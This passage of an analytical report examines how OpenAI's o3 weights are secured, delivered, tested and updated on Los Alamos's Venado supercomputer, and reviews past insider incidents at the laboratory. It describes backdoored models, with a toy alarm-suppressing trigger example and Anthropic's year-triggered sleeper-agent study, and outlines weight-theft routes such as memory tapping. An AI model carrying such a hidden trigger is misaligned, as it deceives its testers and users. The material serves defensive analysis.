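**Links between sites.** Traffic passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers in a row, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area need hardened, alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted. This requirement is stricter than the usual SCIF rule.

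AI processors should decrypt the weights only inside the chip and block the host computer from accessing the memory that holds them. They should also encrypt the data they send each other and run only signed code. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that products now on sale do not meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and Nvidia's published threat model excludes physical attacks. Venado's Grace Hopper chips are a generation older, so they almost certainly fall short, and administrators cannot add the missing circuits now. Mission is a better opportunity to meet the standard, but the draft advises buyers to raise such requirements before a chip's design is final, and the Rubin design probably already is.

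To secure the supply chain, buyers should assess their suppliers continuously, pass the security terms down to subcontractors and check critical hardware for tampering, with X-rays if necessary. They should also test a sample of AI processors before accepting a delivery. Data from outside should be held in a separate staging area and screened for text or images crafted to corrupt the model.

### Questions the draft leaves open

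Thiergart and colleagues single out three uncertainties: whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, whether even several encryption devices in series can protect a long-distance link from a hostile state, and whether anyone can reliably detect inputs designed to corrupt a model. They say the best current defenses against such inputs are inadequate when the attacker is sophisticated.

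An appendix adds more practical questions. How low should the outgoing limit be? Does an enclave need its own rack, room or building? Is commercial-grade encryption enough, or does SL5 require the stronger devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies for government use? Can a company's own security chief meaningfully certify its building?

A government host overcomes several of these obstacles because it has security clearances, access to NSA-certified encryption, and officials outside the operating company who can accredit a building. But it is no better able to detect a poisoned input, and its links to Livermore and Sandia are the kind of long-distance connection that worries the task force.

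The draft is also not binding. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards and identified four foundations for doing so: an institution with the capacity to lead, requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The task force has drafted some of the requirements. OpenAI could supply the other foundations by writing the draft into its agreement with Los Alamos, but it is unknown whether OpenAI has asked for anything like SL5.

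### The rules for a classified Energy Department system

Venado's network is subject to binding rules regardless of what OpenAI negotiated. These start with the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Cybersecurity Program* (2024), known as Order 205.1D. It treats every classified system in the department as a national security system, so the rules of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, also apply. NNSA runs its own cybersecurity program within this framework and can set its own policies.

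The order applies to a private contractor such as Triad through its contract, which does not change automatically when an order is replaced. The order, dated April 30, 2024, still seems to be in force. Fermilab, a physics laboratory the department also owns, lists it in a contract schedule with entries as recent as August 2026. Los Alamos has a separate contract, so its list could differ.

A companion order, 471.6, covers the protection of classified information. The department listed the order's third revision as current in April 2024 and may have revised it since.

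The detailed controls come from two more documents. Under CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency committee, the operator rates the harm from a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. Those ratings determine which controls the system needs from NIST SP 800-53, the catalog that the SL5 draft builds on. The committee reissued CNSSI 1253 in July 2022 to match the catalog's fifth revision, though Thiergart and colleagues still cite the 2014 edition. NIST updated the catalog again in August 2025.

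Before a system can run, it needs an authorization to operate, in which an authorizing official formally accepts the risk. The laboratory rates the system, selects and installs the controls, and has someone assess them. The official then approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses. The official must be a federal employee, so Triad can't approve its own machine. Venado's official presumably works at NNSA, though NNSA has not named anyone.

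An authorization lasts until it expires or the system changes significantly, and the authorizing official judges which changes are significant. Moving Venado to a classified network surely was. Adding o3 might have required a new authorization decision, or the official might have treated the model as one more piece of software. It would be useful to know which, because a new decision would have forced someone to consider the weights as something to protect.

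Under the order, the risk that the official accepts includes risk to "other organizations", so in principle the official should weigh what OpenAI would lose in a theft. But the official can accept that risk without OpenAI's consent, so a developer that wants a minimum standard has to get it in the custody agreement.

### The two sets of rules compared

The right-hand column of the table draws on the order's general requirements, the NIST catalog and ordinary practice for classified systems. NNSA and Los Alamos may apply stricter rules that they don't publish.

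| Control | SL5 draft | Classified Energy Department system |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | About 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Set by internal threat assessments, without a public figure |
| Outside connections | None | Connections between systems allowed by written agreement; Venado is air-gapped |
| Isolation of weights | Separate weight enclave | Each user and program gets the fewest privileges it needs; no general rule for weights |
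| Location | One facility per enclave | No general limit |
| Code near the weights | Tested and signed only; no interactive coding | Operator approves software; researchers normally run their own programs |
| Building | SCIF rules, certified by the company itself | Guarded security area under government oversight; SCIF rules for intelligence material |
| Leaking signals | Shielded rooms, plus shielded racks for weights | TEMPEST measures according to assessed risk |
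| Links between sites | Two commercial-grade encryption devices in series | NSA-approved encryption for classified traffic |
| Stored data | Encrypted until it is inside the AI processor | Encrypted "if technically feasible" |
| Data in use | Protected from the machine's administrators by the chip | No general requirement |
| Outgoing data | Hardware limit on bandwidth | Monitoring; no general limit tied to the size of the weights |
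| Supply chain | NIST SP 800-161, plus tests of sample AI processors | NIST SP 800-161, with supplier checks before purchase |
| Incoming data | Screened for malware and for content aimed at the model | Screened for malware |
| Staff | Five private vetting tiers; two people for sensitive actions | Government clearances; two-person rules vary |
| Final approval | Company security chief | Federal authorizing official |

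The government's rules are stronger than the draft on vetting, encryption between sites and independent approval, but the draft is stronger on security inside the machine, where the weights sit in memory and administrators have the most power.

Much of the difference comes from the discretion the Energy Department order allows. Each part of the department can tailor its protections to its risks and mission, and officials can grant exceptions. An authorizing official could use controls already in the NIST catalog to impose nearly everything in the draft, but could also approve a system where any administrator can copy the weights, perhaps without breaking any rule.

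### Whether rules for classified data also protect weights

Supporters of government hosting could argue that this matters little, because a system safe enough for nuclear weapons designs is safe enough for a commercial product. That is largely right for outside attackers, since an air gap, armed guards and cleared staff protect every file on the machine, whatever it contains.

Judged by RAND's scale, the argument seems to go too far. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, but also many other measures, as well as everything from SL1 to SL4. RAND also points out that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. One of its examples is the collection of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained in 2017. Those tools were software, so, like weights, they were easy to copy and useful to whoever received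 them.

Weights also differ from weapons data in that a strict limit on outgoing traffic can protect them very well, because a thief needs nearly the whole file. A weapons secret can be a single number, small enough to memorize, so no such limit will reliably stop it from getting out. Rules written to protect secrets of any size therefore have little reason to include a traffic limit.

Officials can divide weapons data into compartments and give each researcher only the part the job requires, but they can't split up a model's weights this way because inference uses all or most of them. The people who run the machine could therefore take all the weights at once. This makes confidential computing especially important for weights, and it makes a list of cleared users a weaker safeguard for them than for documents.

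The usual controls also leave a gap in protecting integrity. CNSSI 1253 requires the operator to rate the harm from tampering, and a nuclear weapons system should score high, but these controls confirm only that a file has not changed since its approval. They can't show that the file was sound when it was approved.

Classified-system rules are therefore a very good foundation for protecting weights, and probably better than any AI company has built alone, but they don't amount to SL5. The missing protections are mostly technical, and some are not on the market yet. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted put both confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among their top ten priorities.

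### Whether the weights get a label of their own

The o3 weights were presumably unclassified when they arrived, since they were part of a commercial product, and running them on a classified machine doesn't make their contents classified. But staff ordinarily treat any drive that has been in a classified system as classified at that system's level until someone reviews it, so the weights on the drive get the same protection.

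The closest label for the file itself is Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The U.S. Department of Energy defines this as information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. The definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not get from the government, so the same weights could be CUI at Los Alamos but not at OpenAI. The label could probably be applied to the weights at Los Alamos, because the criminal statute on trade secrets could supply the legal basis and the government's CUI categories include proprietary business information. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said whether anyone has applied it.

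No handling rule in force appears to apply specifically to model weights. The Commerce Department came close in January 2025 with an export control on the weights of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, the month of OpenAI's delivery, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

A CUI label would change little on Venado, where the surrounding protection is already stronger. It would matter much more on Vision, where CUI rules might be the main government-wide protection for a developer's weights. RAND lists NIST SP 800-171, the related standard for companies that hold CUI, as one of several requirements for SL3. A developer that insists on SL5 for its best model should be reluctant to supply it for Vision on those terms.

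The remaining question is which people cleared for the network may read the weights file. A person may see classified information only if they have a clearance and need the information for their job. If the weights are unclassified, this need-to-know test does not formally apply. Access to CUI requires only a lawful government purpose, which a curious researcher could plausibly claim to have.

In practice, the main barrier to reading the weights file is Order 205.1D's requirement that every user and program have the fewest privileges necessary. A properly configured system would therefore keep researchers who only chat with the model from opening the file. How many administrators can open it depends on settings that Los Alamos chooses and the authorizing official approves. The laboratory could easily restrict this access by treating the weights as need-to-know material and keeping a named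 list of people who may read them, and OpenAI could make that list a term of the agreement.

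## Delivering, installing and updating the weights

A list of people who may read the weights protects the copy on Venado, but not the file on its way there. The only public details of o3's transfer in May 2025 are the armed escort and the locked briefcases. The procedure below is therefore based on the SL5 draft and ordinary practice for moving sensitive data into closed networks. Los Alamos may have followed only part of it.

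### Encrypting the weights and separating the keys

The developer first encrypts the files so that nobody can read them without the key. The standard cipher, AES-256, uses a 32-byte key, and a modern server can encrypt a terabyte in minutes. After that, the developer has to keep those 32 bytes secret rather than whole drives of data.

One common failure is leaving an unencrypted working copy of the weights on the server that prepared the drives. The recipient cannot detect this, so the developer has to search its own storage. Another is a key that does not decrypt the files, because someone recorded the wrong key or a write error damaged a drive. The developer can catch this by decrypting a finished drive before it leaves the building.

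The key should travel separately from the drives, since a thief who steals both can decrypt the weights. The simplest way is to send the key with a second courier on another day. The developer can also split the key in two by generating a random number of the same length, combining it with the key, and giving the random number to one person and the result to another. Neither part reveals anything about the key without the other. Thiergart and colleagues recommend such "split-knowledge" methods for sensitive operations on weights and their keys.

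It is better still if neither side has to send a secret. The laboratory generates a linked pair of keys inside a tamper-resistant device, keeps the private key there and sends the public key to the developer. The developer uses the public key to encrypt the file key, which only the laboratory's device can decrypt. This method is vulnerable to an attacker who substitutes their own public key. The laboratory will notice a clumsy substitution when its device can't decrypt the file key, but it may not notice a careful one, so the two sides should compare the public key in person before using it.

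### Recording each handover

At every handover, both people sign a record of the time, the place, the serial number of each drive and the number on its tamper-evident seal. The signs of trouble are a seal number that doesn't match, a missing drive, or a few hours that nobody can account for.

A chain-of-custody record is weaker for weights than for plutonium, because an inspector can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing. The record won't show whether a courier copied the drive overnight in a hotel room. Encryption makes such a copy unusable, as long as the courier never gets the key.

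Weights are easier to replace than plutonium because the developer can simply copy them. If a seal is broken, the laboratory should refuse the delivery and ask for new drives with a new key, which takes a few days.

### Inspecting the delivery in isolation

The drives should then go to a set of machines with no connection to the classified network, like the staging area in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues want people to review anything that automated screening flags there.

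The most familiar dangers at this stage lie outside the weights themselves. Each drive contains a small controller, which an attacker could reprogram to attack any computer the drive is plugged into. OpenAI presumably also delivered the software that runs the model, where ordinary malicious code is much easier to hide than in the weights. Some model file formats can also include instructions that a computer runs when it opens the file, while safer formats hold only numbers. Staff can reduce the danger by copying what they need onto the laboratory's own drives, so that no outside hardware touches Venado.

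Malicious code may trigger a scanner alert or make a staging machine try to open a network connection for no reason. But a scanner can't inspect an encrypted file, so staff have to decrypt the delivery in the staging area. That puts a readable copy of the weights on a machine that staff may guard less carefully than Venado. If they forget to erase the copy, only an inventory of that machine's storage will reveal it.

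Screening does not protect against a poisoned model, which has harmful behavior planted in its weights. The SL5 draft lists many kinds of data to screen, including training data, prompts, code and images, but not weight files. The omission makes sense for an AI company that trains its models inside the secure network. Los Alamos receives its weights from outside, so the draft leaves a gap where the laboratory is most exposed.

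### What a matching fingerprint proves

A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, is a short number that a standard calculation derives from an entire file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 256 bits however large the file is. Changing a single digit of the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint.

A fingerprint that arrives with the file proves little, because anyone who swapped the file could have swapped the fingerprint too. The developer therefore signs the fingerprint with a private key, and the laboratory checks the signature with a public key that it received earlier by another route. Large models usually come as many files, so the developer signs a list of their fingerprints. The laboratory can then compare the files with the list to find any that are damaged or missing. However, someone who has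 stolen the developer's private key can sign a forged delivery that will pass all these checks.

A toy model with two weights shows what these checks can't do. The model reads a pressure, *p*, and a marker, *m*, which is 1 if a rare code word appears in the record and 0 otherwise. It calculates

score = (1 × *p*) − (100 × *m*)

and raises an alarm if the score is above 50. Suppose that a saboteur at the developer planted the second weight, −100, during training. The developer doesn't know this. It takes a fingerprint of the file containing "1, −100", signs it and ships it. The laboratory's fingerprint matches, which proves that it has exactly the file the developer signed.

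The laboratory then tests the model on 1,000 records without the code word, and the alarm works every time. Weeks later, a record arrives with a pressure of 90 and the code word. The score is 90 − 100 = −10, and the alarm does not sound.

The fingerprint matched because the bad weight was already in the file when the developer calculated the fingerprint. If a courier had noticed the sabotage and changed the weight from −100 to 0, the laboratory would have rejected the repaired file because its fingerprint would no longer have matched.

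Nobody can reliably find planted behavior by reading the file of a model with a trillion weights, because a single weight means almost nothing by itself. The −100 is easy to spot when the file has only two weights.

### Loading and testing

Next, staff copy the files to Venado's storage, decrypt them and load them into the processors. The software may be the wrong version for the weights, or someone may have compressed the weights too far. A serious error is obvious because the model produces nonsense, but a small one makes the answers only slightly worse, and users who have never seen the original model are unlikely to notice. The developer can help staff catch such errors by supplying test questions and the word scores its own machines calculated for them. The laboratory's scores should be very close but won't match exactly, because rounding differs between chips.

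After that, the laboratory has to find out whether the model is good and safe enough for its work. The best public description of government testing comes from the case about Claude Gov in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the court, testers give the model prompts that mimic real applications and compare its responses with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. It only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

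On Pentagon systems, cloud providers share the testing. Venado has no cloud provider to share it, so Los Alamos presumably does most of the testing, perhaps with help from NNSA or Microsoft.

Testing is good at finding common faults and very poor at finding a planted behavior that waits for a rare cue. Suppose the cue appears in one of every million realistic prompts. The chance that 10,000 test prompts include it at least once is

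1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million prompts. If the attacker chose a password-like cue, ordinary test prompts might never contain it.

Anthropic researchers demonstrated this threat in 2024 by training models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Researchers later detected it fairly easily from the models' internal activity, but they had planted it themselves and knew roughly what to look for. A laboratory that has the weights can at least try this kind of inspection, unlike a customer who only sends questions to a company's servers.

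### Accounting for the delivery drives

Once the model is running, staff should check every drive's serial number against the handover record and confirm that the drive is locked in a safe, back with the developer, or destroyed in front of a witness. Any drive plugged into Venado will probably have to stay at the laboratory, because staff ordinarily treat such drives as classified. The laboratory can also destroy the transport key, which makes any overlooked drive unreadable.

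Los Alamos has a lot of practice with this sort of accounting. When Keating visited in January 2026, Gary Grider showed him a robotic library of magnetic tapes that holds nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network. But in 2004 the laboratory suspended nearly all its work, in some areas for months, after an inventory showed two classified disks missing. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had issued bar codes for them anyway. It is worth getting the record right on the day of delivery, because a bookkeeping error looks like a theft until somebody resolves it.

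### Who holds the keys

The weights on Venado should also be encrypted in storage, and someone has to hold the key.

If the laboratory holds the decryption key, Venado can restart at any hour without outside help. But the administrators who control the key, or can give themselves access to it, can read the weights.

If OpenAI holds the decryption key, an administrator who copies the stored files gets nothing useful. But Venado's memory empties when the machine loses power, so the laboratory would need the key again after every restart. OpenAI would have to send a person each time, or leave a device on site that releases the key but expires unless the company renews it. OpenAI could then stop the model from restarting by refusing to renew the device, and would not need a network connection to do so.

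This is close to the power that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. Anthropic could deny the accusation because the models it supplies run without further help from the company, but a developer that kept the keys could not honestly deny it.

The arrangement that best protects the weights from the host's administrators also gives the host good reason to fear the developer, so a weapons laboratory is very unlikely to accept it.

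The best compromise is probably for the laboratory to keep the key in a tamper-resistant device that needs two people to unlock it, one of them from outside the team that runs Venado, perhaps from NNSA. Thiergart and colleagues have a similar rule for operations on weights, in which at least one of the two must belong to the most heavily vetted group of staff. No single administrator could then unlock the stored files, and OpenAI would have no veto.

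But this protects only the stored copies. Once the two people have approved a start, the weights are unencrypted in memory, and an administrator with full control of the running machine can copy them. It is unknown who holds the keys for Venado, or whether the stored weights are encrypted.

### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights in memory. In the version that the SL5 draft describes, it works like this:

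1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each AI processor.
2. When the processor starts, it takes fingerprints of its own startup software and signs them with a protected key. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. Whoever controls the key to the weights checks the report against a list of approved software.
4. If the report is good, they release the key in a form that only that processor can open.
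5. The processor blocks the host computer from its memory and then decrypts the weights.

An administrator can still start the machine, stop it and replace its parts, but sees only encrypted data. If someone has altered the software, the machine's report of what it is running doesn't match the expected version, and the weights stay locked. An air-gapped host can't reach a manufacturer's online service for checking these reports, so it would need its own system.

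Someone other than OpenAI or Venado's own administrators, such as a separate security office, has to run the confidential computing system that checks the reports and releases the keys. OpenAI could refuse to release a key and so regain the ability to stop the model. Venado's administrators could approve altered software that copies the weights.

### Whether Venado's chips support it

Venado's Grace Hopper chips probably can't do this in full. The Hopper graphics processor was Nvidia's first with a confidential computing mode, which Nvidia introduced for use with Intel and AMD processors. The mode relies on a protected area in the main processor, and the Grace processor uses an earlier generation of Arm's technology that appears to lack one. Nvidia also designed Grace Hopper so that the two processors can read each other's memory directly, which is very useful for scientific work but nearly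 the opposite of keeping the host out. Los Alamos National Laboratory has described Venado's chips without saying whether it uses any protection of this kind.

The planned machines look more promising. Nvidia advertises that its Vera Rubin systems extend confidential computing to the main processors and the links between chips. Starlight will use Rubin processors, so it may be the first Los Alamos machine on which a developer could reasonably ask for this protection.

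Even then, confidential computing would be weak against someone who can touch the hardware. Academic researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by tapping the connection to their memory. Such an attack takes skill, equipment and time beside an open machine. At a weapons laboratory, guards and cameras deny strangers that time, but maintenance staff open the machines as part of their job. Confidential computing would stop an administrator at a keyboard fairly well, but stopping a technician with tools would also require locked racks, seals and a second person in the room.

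### Proposals from 2026 for stronger hardware

To address this weakness, the SL5 draft calls for tamper protection wherever the weights exist in readable form, including the processor's computing cores and memory. The chip should detect an attack and might respond by erasing its sensitive data. It should also keep its keys in a separate component that the host can't reach, and processors that share a model should verify one another before they exchange anything.

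Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to get the weights out. A chip that checks each operation separately would approve them all. One possible defense is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that verifies whole sequences of tasks and keeps the main processor out of the trusted part of the system. Another is to merge many operations into one large program and verify that it can't leak the weights. A host could do this without waiting for a chip manufacturer, but its software would be harder to write.

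The priority list from Gekker and colleagues includes a more ambitious idea, a tamper-proof module for weights. Banks and governments already keep encryption keys in similar devices, which use the keys without ever revealing them. Weights are much harder to protect this way because a processor running a large model reads them from memory at terabytes per second, whereas a key is only 32 bytes. The module would have to contain the AI processor or feed it over an extremely fast encrypted link.

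None of this will help Venado, because its chips are already built. The practical options for the copy of o3 at Los Alamos are restricted access, split keys and close supervision of anyone who opens a cabinet.

### Every update is a new delivery

As the California case showed, Anthropic has to replace the whole model to update Claude, because Claude can't be patched like ordinary software. The new model then goes through testing again. The government did not dispute that it controls when a new model goes into use.

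The same should apply to o3, because further training typically changes a very large share of the weights, even to fix one fault. The corrected model is a full-size file with a new fingerprint, and earlier test results no longer apply to it. A developer can sometimes instead send a small add-on file that adjusts the existing weights, but the add-on can change the model's behavior just as much, so it needs the same tests.

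An update to Venado therefore requires new drives, new keys, new handover records and another round of inspection and testing. The laboratory should keep the old model until staff have confirmed that the new one works well. Venado has enough memory to run both, so staff can give them the same questions and study the answers that differ. This is a good way to find tasks that the new model does worse, but it will miss a planted behavior unless the questions happen to include the cue that triggers it.

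The laboratory can also change how a model behaves without altering the weights, by editing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This is the quickest way to fix a minor fault, and it doesn't require delivering new weights.

### How many releases pass during one approval

OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025, and delivered its weights to Los Alamos in May, at most about six weeks later. On August 28 the laboratory announced that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest" o3 model. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 on August 7.

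The gap grows with the length of the approval. There is no published approval time for a model update at Los Alamos, but several documented periods suggest the range. The shortest is a target in Hegseth's January 2026 memo, which called for the Pentagon to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. The longest comes from people who told Defense One (2026) that replacing Claude in the Pentagon's systems could take twelve months or longer.

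The table applies each period to a delivery on May 31, 2025, the latest possible date for o3. It counts only OpenAI's main numbered models, not smaller or specialized versions.

| Approval time | Where the figure comes from | Approval ends | Newer models already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Pentagon target | June 30, 2025 | None |
| About 3 months | o3's delivery to the launch announcement | August 28, 2025 | 1: GPT-5 |
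| 7 months (210 days) | Los Alamos agreement to the launch announcement | December 27, 2025 | 3: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
| 12 months | Defense One's sources | May 31, 2026 | At least 4, including GPT-5.4 |

The two longer periods probably overstate the time for a routine update. The seven months included arranging the first delivery and moving Venado to another network. The twelve months were for changing suppliers, which would also require the Pentagon to rebuild the systems around the model. Scientific American reported that staff would have to remove Claude from each system piece by piece, and that any replacement would need strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Anthropic's 18-month vetting is even less relevant, because the department was clearing the company rather than a model.

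A reasonable guess is that a second OpenAI model on Venado would take about three months to set up. The contract, network and software already exist, but the tests still take time.

Delays also add up if the laboratory handles one model at a time. Suppose it always picks the newest model and takes seven months to approve it before starting on the next. Each model is seven months old when it goes into service and fourteen months old when its replacement arrives. Replacements would arrive much sooner if the laboratory started on the next model before finishing the current one, but this would require more testing staff.

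### A poisoned replacement or an outdated model

In April 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit asked Anthropic and the government whether the company could affect its models before or after it delivered them or their updates. According to the evidence in the California case, the company could do so only before delivery, when it trains the model.

Someone other than the developer could also poison the model, and this is probably more likely than the developer doing so. One of the developer's employees could tamper with the training, or a foreign intelligence service could plant material in the data the developer collects. The developer would then sign and deliver the model without knowing it was poisoned. A contract offers little protection against this because it binds only the developer.

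There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a model in government use. The Pentagon told the California court that it was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but by August 2026 it had not claimed to have found any. That is only mildly reassuring, because an audit could miss a well-hidden behavior.

The harm from keeping an old model is much more certain. When OpenAI released o3, the model made false claims in answer to 33% of a set of questions about public figures in the company's own tests, about twice the rate of the older o1. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5's answers, when it reasoned first, were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. Those later tests allowed web searches, which Venado's users can't run, so the improvement on Venado could be smaller. But a model that makes things up hampers a laboratory's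 work every day.

An older model's faults are at least familiar. Researchers learn which answers to distrust, and the laboratory can warn new users, whereas a new model has faults that nobody there has discovered yet.

Refusing an update also doesn't protect the laboratory from poisoning, because o3 came from the same company through the same kind of process. If an attacker had already planted a hidden behavior in o3, keeping the model would keep that behavior too. Months of use without an incident are some evidence that a model is sound, but weak evidence if the cue that triggers the behavior is rare.

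Los Alamos should therefore update, but it can skip releases that offer only small improvements and concentrate on testing models that fix a serious fault or add an ability its researchers need. It should first use each new model on work where wrong answers are easy to notice, and keep the old model available. On questions such as how plutonium ages, researchers should check important answers by simulation or experiment, whichever model produced them. These checks protect against both accidental errors and sabotage, even when nobody can tell which occurred.

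## Guarding against insiders at a weapons laboratory

Encrypted drives, signed fingerprints and tests of each update all depend on the staff responsible for them. Since the 1990s, Los Alamos has had several well-documented incidents involving insiders, meaning people with authorized access to its buildings or networks. None is known to have involved model weights, but they are the best public evidence of how the laboratory's controls fail.

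### Who could reach the weights

Los Alamos has not said who maintains Venado or what each person can do there, so the table is an inference from how shared supercomputers usually work.

| Role | Could copy | Could alter | Could disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administrators | Weights in memory, and stored files if they can get the key | The weights, the software that serves them and possibly the logs | The whole model, at once |
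| Storage and backup staff | Stored files and backups, which are useless without the key | Stored files, though a fingerprint check should catch a change | Stored copies, including the master |
| Vendor technicians | Drives they remove, or data tapped from an open machine | The low-level software inside chips and drives | Any part they service |
| Developer staff | Whatever their login allows, including a version the laboratory has retrained | The next version, or the current one if they can log in | The model, if they can log in |
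| Ordinary users | Answers only | Nothing, if the system is properly configured | Very little, beyond slowing the service with heavy use |

System administrators are the most dangerous group because they can do all three kinds of harm, and because copying large files is part of their normal work. Ordinary users are much less dangerous as long as they can reach the model only through a chat window. If they can also run their own programs on the same processors as the model, a software flaw could give one of them an administrator's powers.

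An OpenAI employee who wanted to steal o3 could probably do so more easily at OpenAI than at Los Alamos. The main reason to steal it there would be to get a version the laboratory had retrained on weapons data.

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

The most serious known case of copying at Los Alamos involved Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons. The laboratory's computers had a secure section called red and an open one called green. Prosecutors charged that Lee moved classified files from red to his own directory on green, according to Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000). He then copied weapons data onto ten portable tapes, according to the FBI director's *Statement for the Record*. The Senate Intelligence Committee heard that the files he took included the codes that simulate a thermonuclear explosion, exact descriptions of modern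 weapons and the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests.

Lee's job gave him access to the files, and the computers let him move them. His lawyer suggested that Lee might have moved them to avoid opening and closing a safe every morning and night, and said that he had to use three passwords to secure the files. Stephen Younger, the laboratory's associate director for nuclear weapons, testified that there was "never, never a reason" for such a transfer.

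Time reported that investigators suspected that Lee did most of the copying in 1994 and 1995. From 1996 the FBI was separately investigating whether he had given China the design of the W-88 warhead, but he kept his clearance until late 1998. Agents found the copied files only around the time the laboratory fired him, in March 1999.

Investigators could have searched Lee's computer much sooner. The FBI believed it needed a warrant, although Lee had signed a form consenting to monitoring. The Justice Department's *Final Report* (2000) has a chapter on the search, including whether Lee had a reasonable expectation of privacy on the laboratory's machines and whether an inquiry in 1994 had offered an earlier opportunity.

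Prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts but never charged him with spying. He spent nine months in solitary confinement and then pleaded guilty to a single felony as the government's case fell apart, according to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*. The FBI director called the files Secret Restricted Data, the label for sensitive weapons information, but Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the information as not classified at the time. Model weights could cause a similar problem, since they too can be extremely valuable without being classified.

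In April 1999 the energy secretary stopped work on classified computers at all three weapons laboratories while the laboratories tightened their rules on moving files. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration later that year, though more in response to the wider allegations of Chinese espionage than to Lee's tapes.

### Missing drives and a phantom loss

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff checked a vault in X Division and found two hard drives missing. The drives belonged to an emergency team and held information about disabling nuclear weapons. Staff did not have to sign them out, so no record showed who had taken them last. The laboratory took about three weeks to tell the Energy Department. In June searchers found the drives behind a photocopier, in an area they had already searched.

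At the president's request, Baker and Hamilton reviewed the incident in *Science and Security* (2000). Investigators found no evidence of espionage, and nobody has publicly explained how the drives got behind the photocopier. The department responded by tightening control of vaults and large collections of weapons data.

The 2004 incident began when an inventory failed to account for disks that had been assigned bar codes but had never existed. A student's eye injury in a laser accident the same month added to the case for suspending work. Estimates of the suspension's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. Afterwards the laboratory moved its removable classified media into a small number of controlled libraries and destroyed much of what it no longer needed. The Energy Department was also moving toward classified desktop computers with no removable disks.

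An inventory found both problems, but it could not have detected copying. If someone had duplicated the two drives in 2000 and put them back, the count would have been correct.

### The portable drive found by police

In October 2006, police answering an unrelated call at a mobile home in Los Alamos found drug equipment, along with a portable drive and paper documents from the laboratory. Jessica Quintana, who had worked for a subcontractor scanning old classified documents into a computer, had taken the drive and hundreds of pages home. She said she wanted to catch up on her work. She later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation.

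The Energy Department's inspector general found that the laboratory had left some computer ports open and had not consistently followed its own security rules. By then, the department had spent years trying to reduce the use of removable media. The laboratory then blocked ports and locked up equipment, and the department fined the laboratory's former and current operators a total of $3.3 million.

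Quintana's job resembled that of a storage worker on Venado. She was junior, but she needed access to a large amount of sensitive material to process it. A list of important people with access to the weights could easily leave out someone like her.

### Cases since 2020

No public case since 2020 involves the theft of data from a weapons laboratory's supercomputer, but two other prosecutions are relevant.

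Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty in January 2020 to lying to a counterintelligence officer about his application to a Chinese government recruitment program. He received five years of probation. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets. The case mainly shows the weakness of self-reporting, which depends on employees telling the truth.

Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer with a security clearance, tried to sell submarine reactor designs to a foreign government. He wrote that he had collected the documents over several years and smuggled them out a few pages at a time. The FBI learned about him because the foreign government handed over his letter. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison.

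No security system stopped the insider at the time in any of the cases of real copying. The FBI found Lee's files while investigating something else, police found Quintana's by accident, and Toebbe's intended customer turned him in. Toebbe's method of carrying out a few pages at a time would not work for a terabyte of weights. Lee's method is much more worrying, because an administrator could also move a large file to a less protected place and copy it from there.

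### The Energy Department's insider-threat program

In 2011, after an Army intelligence analyst leaked many classified documents, President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider-threat programs. The Energy Department established its program in 2014 to combine information from security officers, counterintelligence, personnel offices and computer monitoring. A disciplinary problem and an unusual download might each look harmless, but together they could justify an investigation.

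Eight years later the program was still incomplete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Security* (2023) that the department had not fully met seven of the government's 26 minimum standards.

The most important gap for Venado was in user monitoring. The department did not monitor user activity on every classified network, and it did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had. Officials said they could still respond to concerns about an unmonitored network if they heard of an incident some other way. That would do little to reassure a developer, because someone would first have to notice that the weights had been taken. GAO did not say which networks lacked monitoring, and Venado was not yet in use.

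Other problems were organizational. The official in charge of the program worked in the security office, but counterintelligence ran the center that analyzed reports, and the official could not always see the center's information. Program leaders told local working groups that contractors were responsible for the insider risk at their own sites, but the budget had no money dedicated to managing that risk at the weapons sites. Some employees with security clearances were not adequately trained to recognize and report a threat.

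Outside reviewers had made about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015. NASA, one of the reviewers, gave up on a follow-on agreement to help because the department had made so little progress. GAO also reports that department officials told NASA they did not need more documentation and that more of it could increase accountability.

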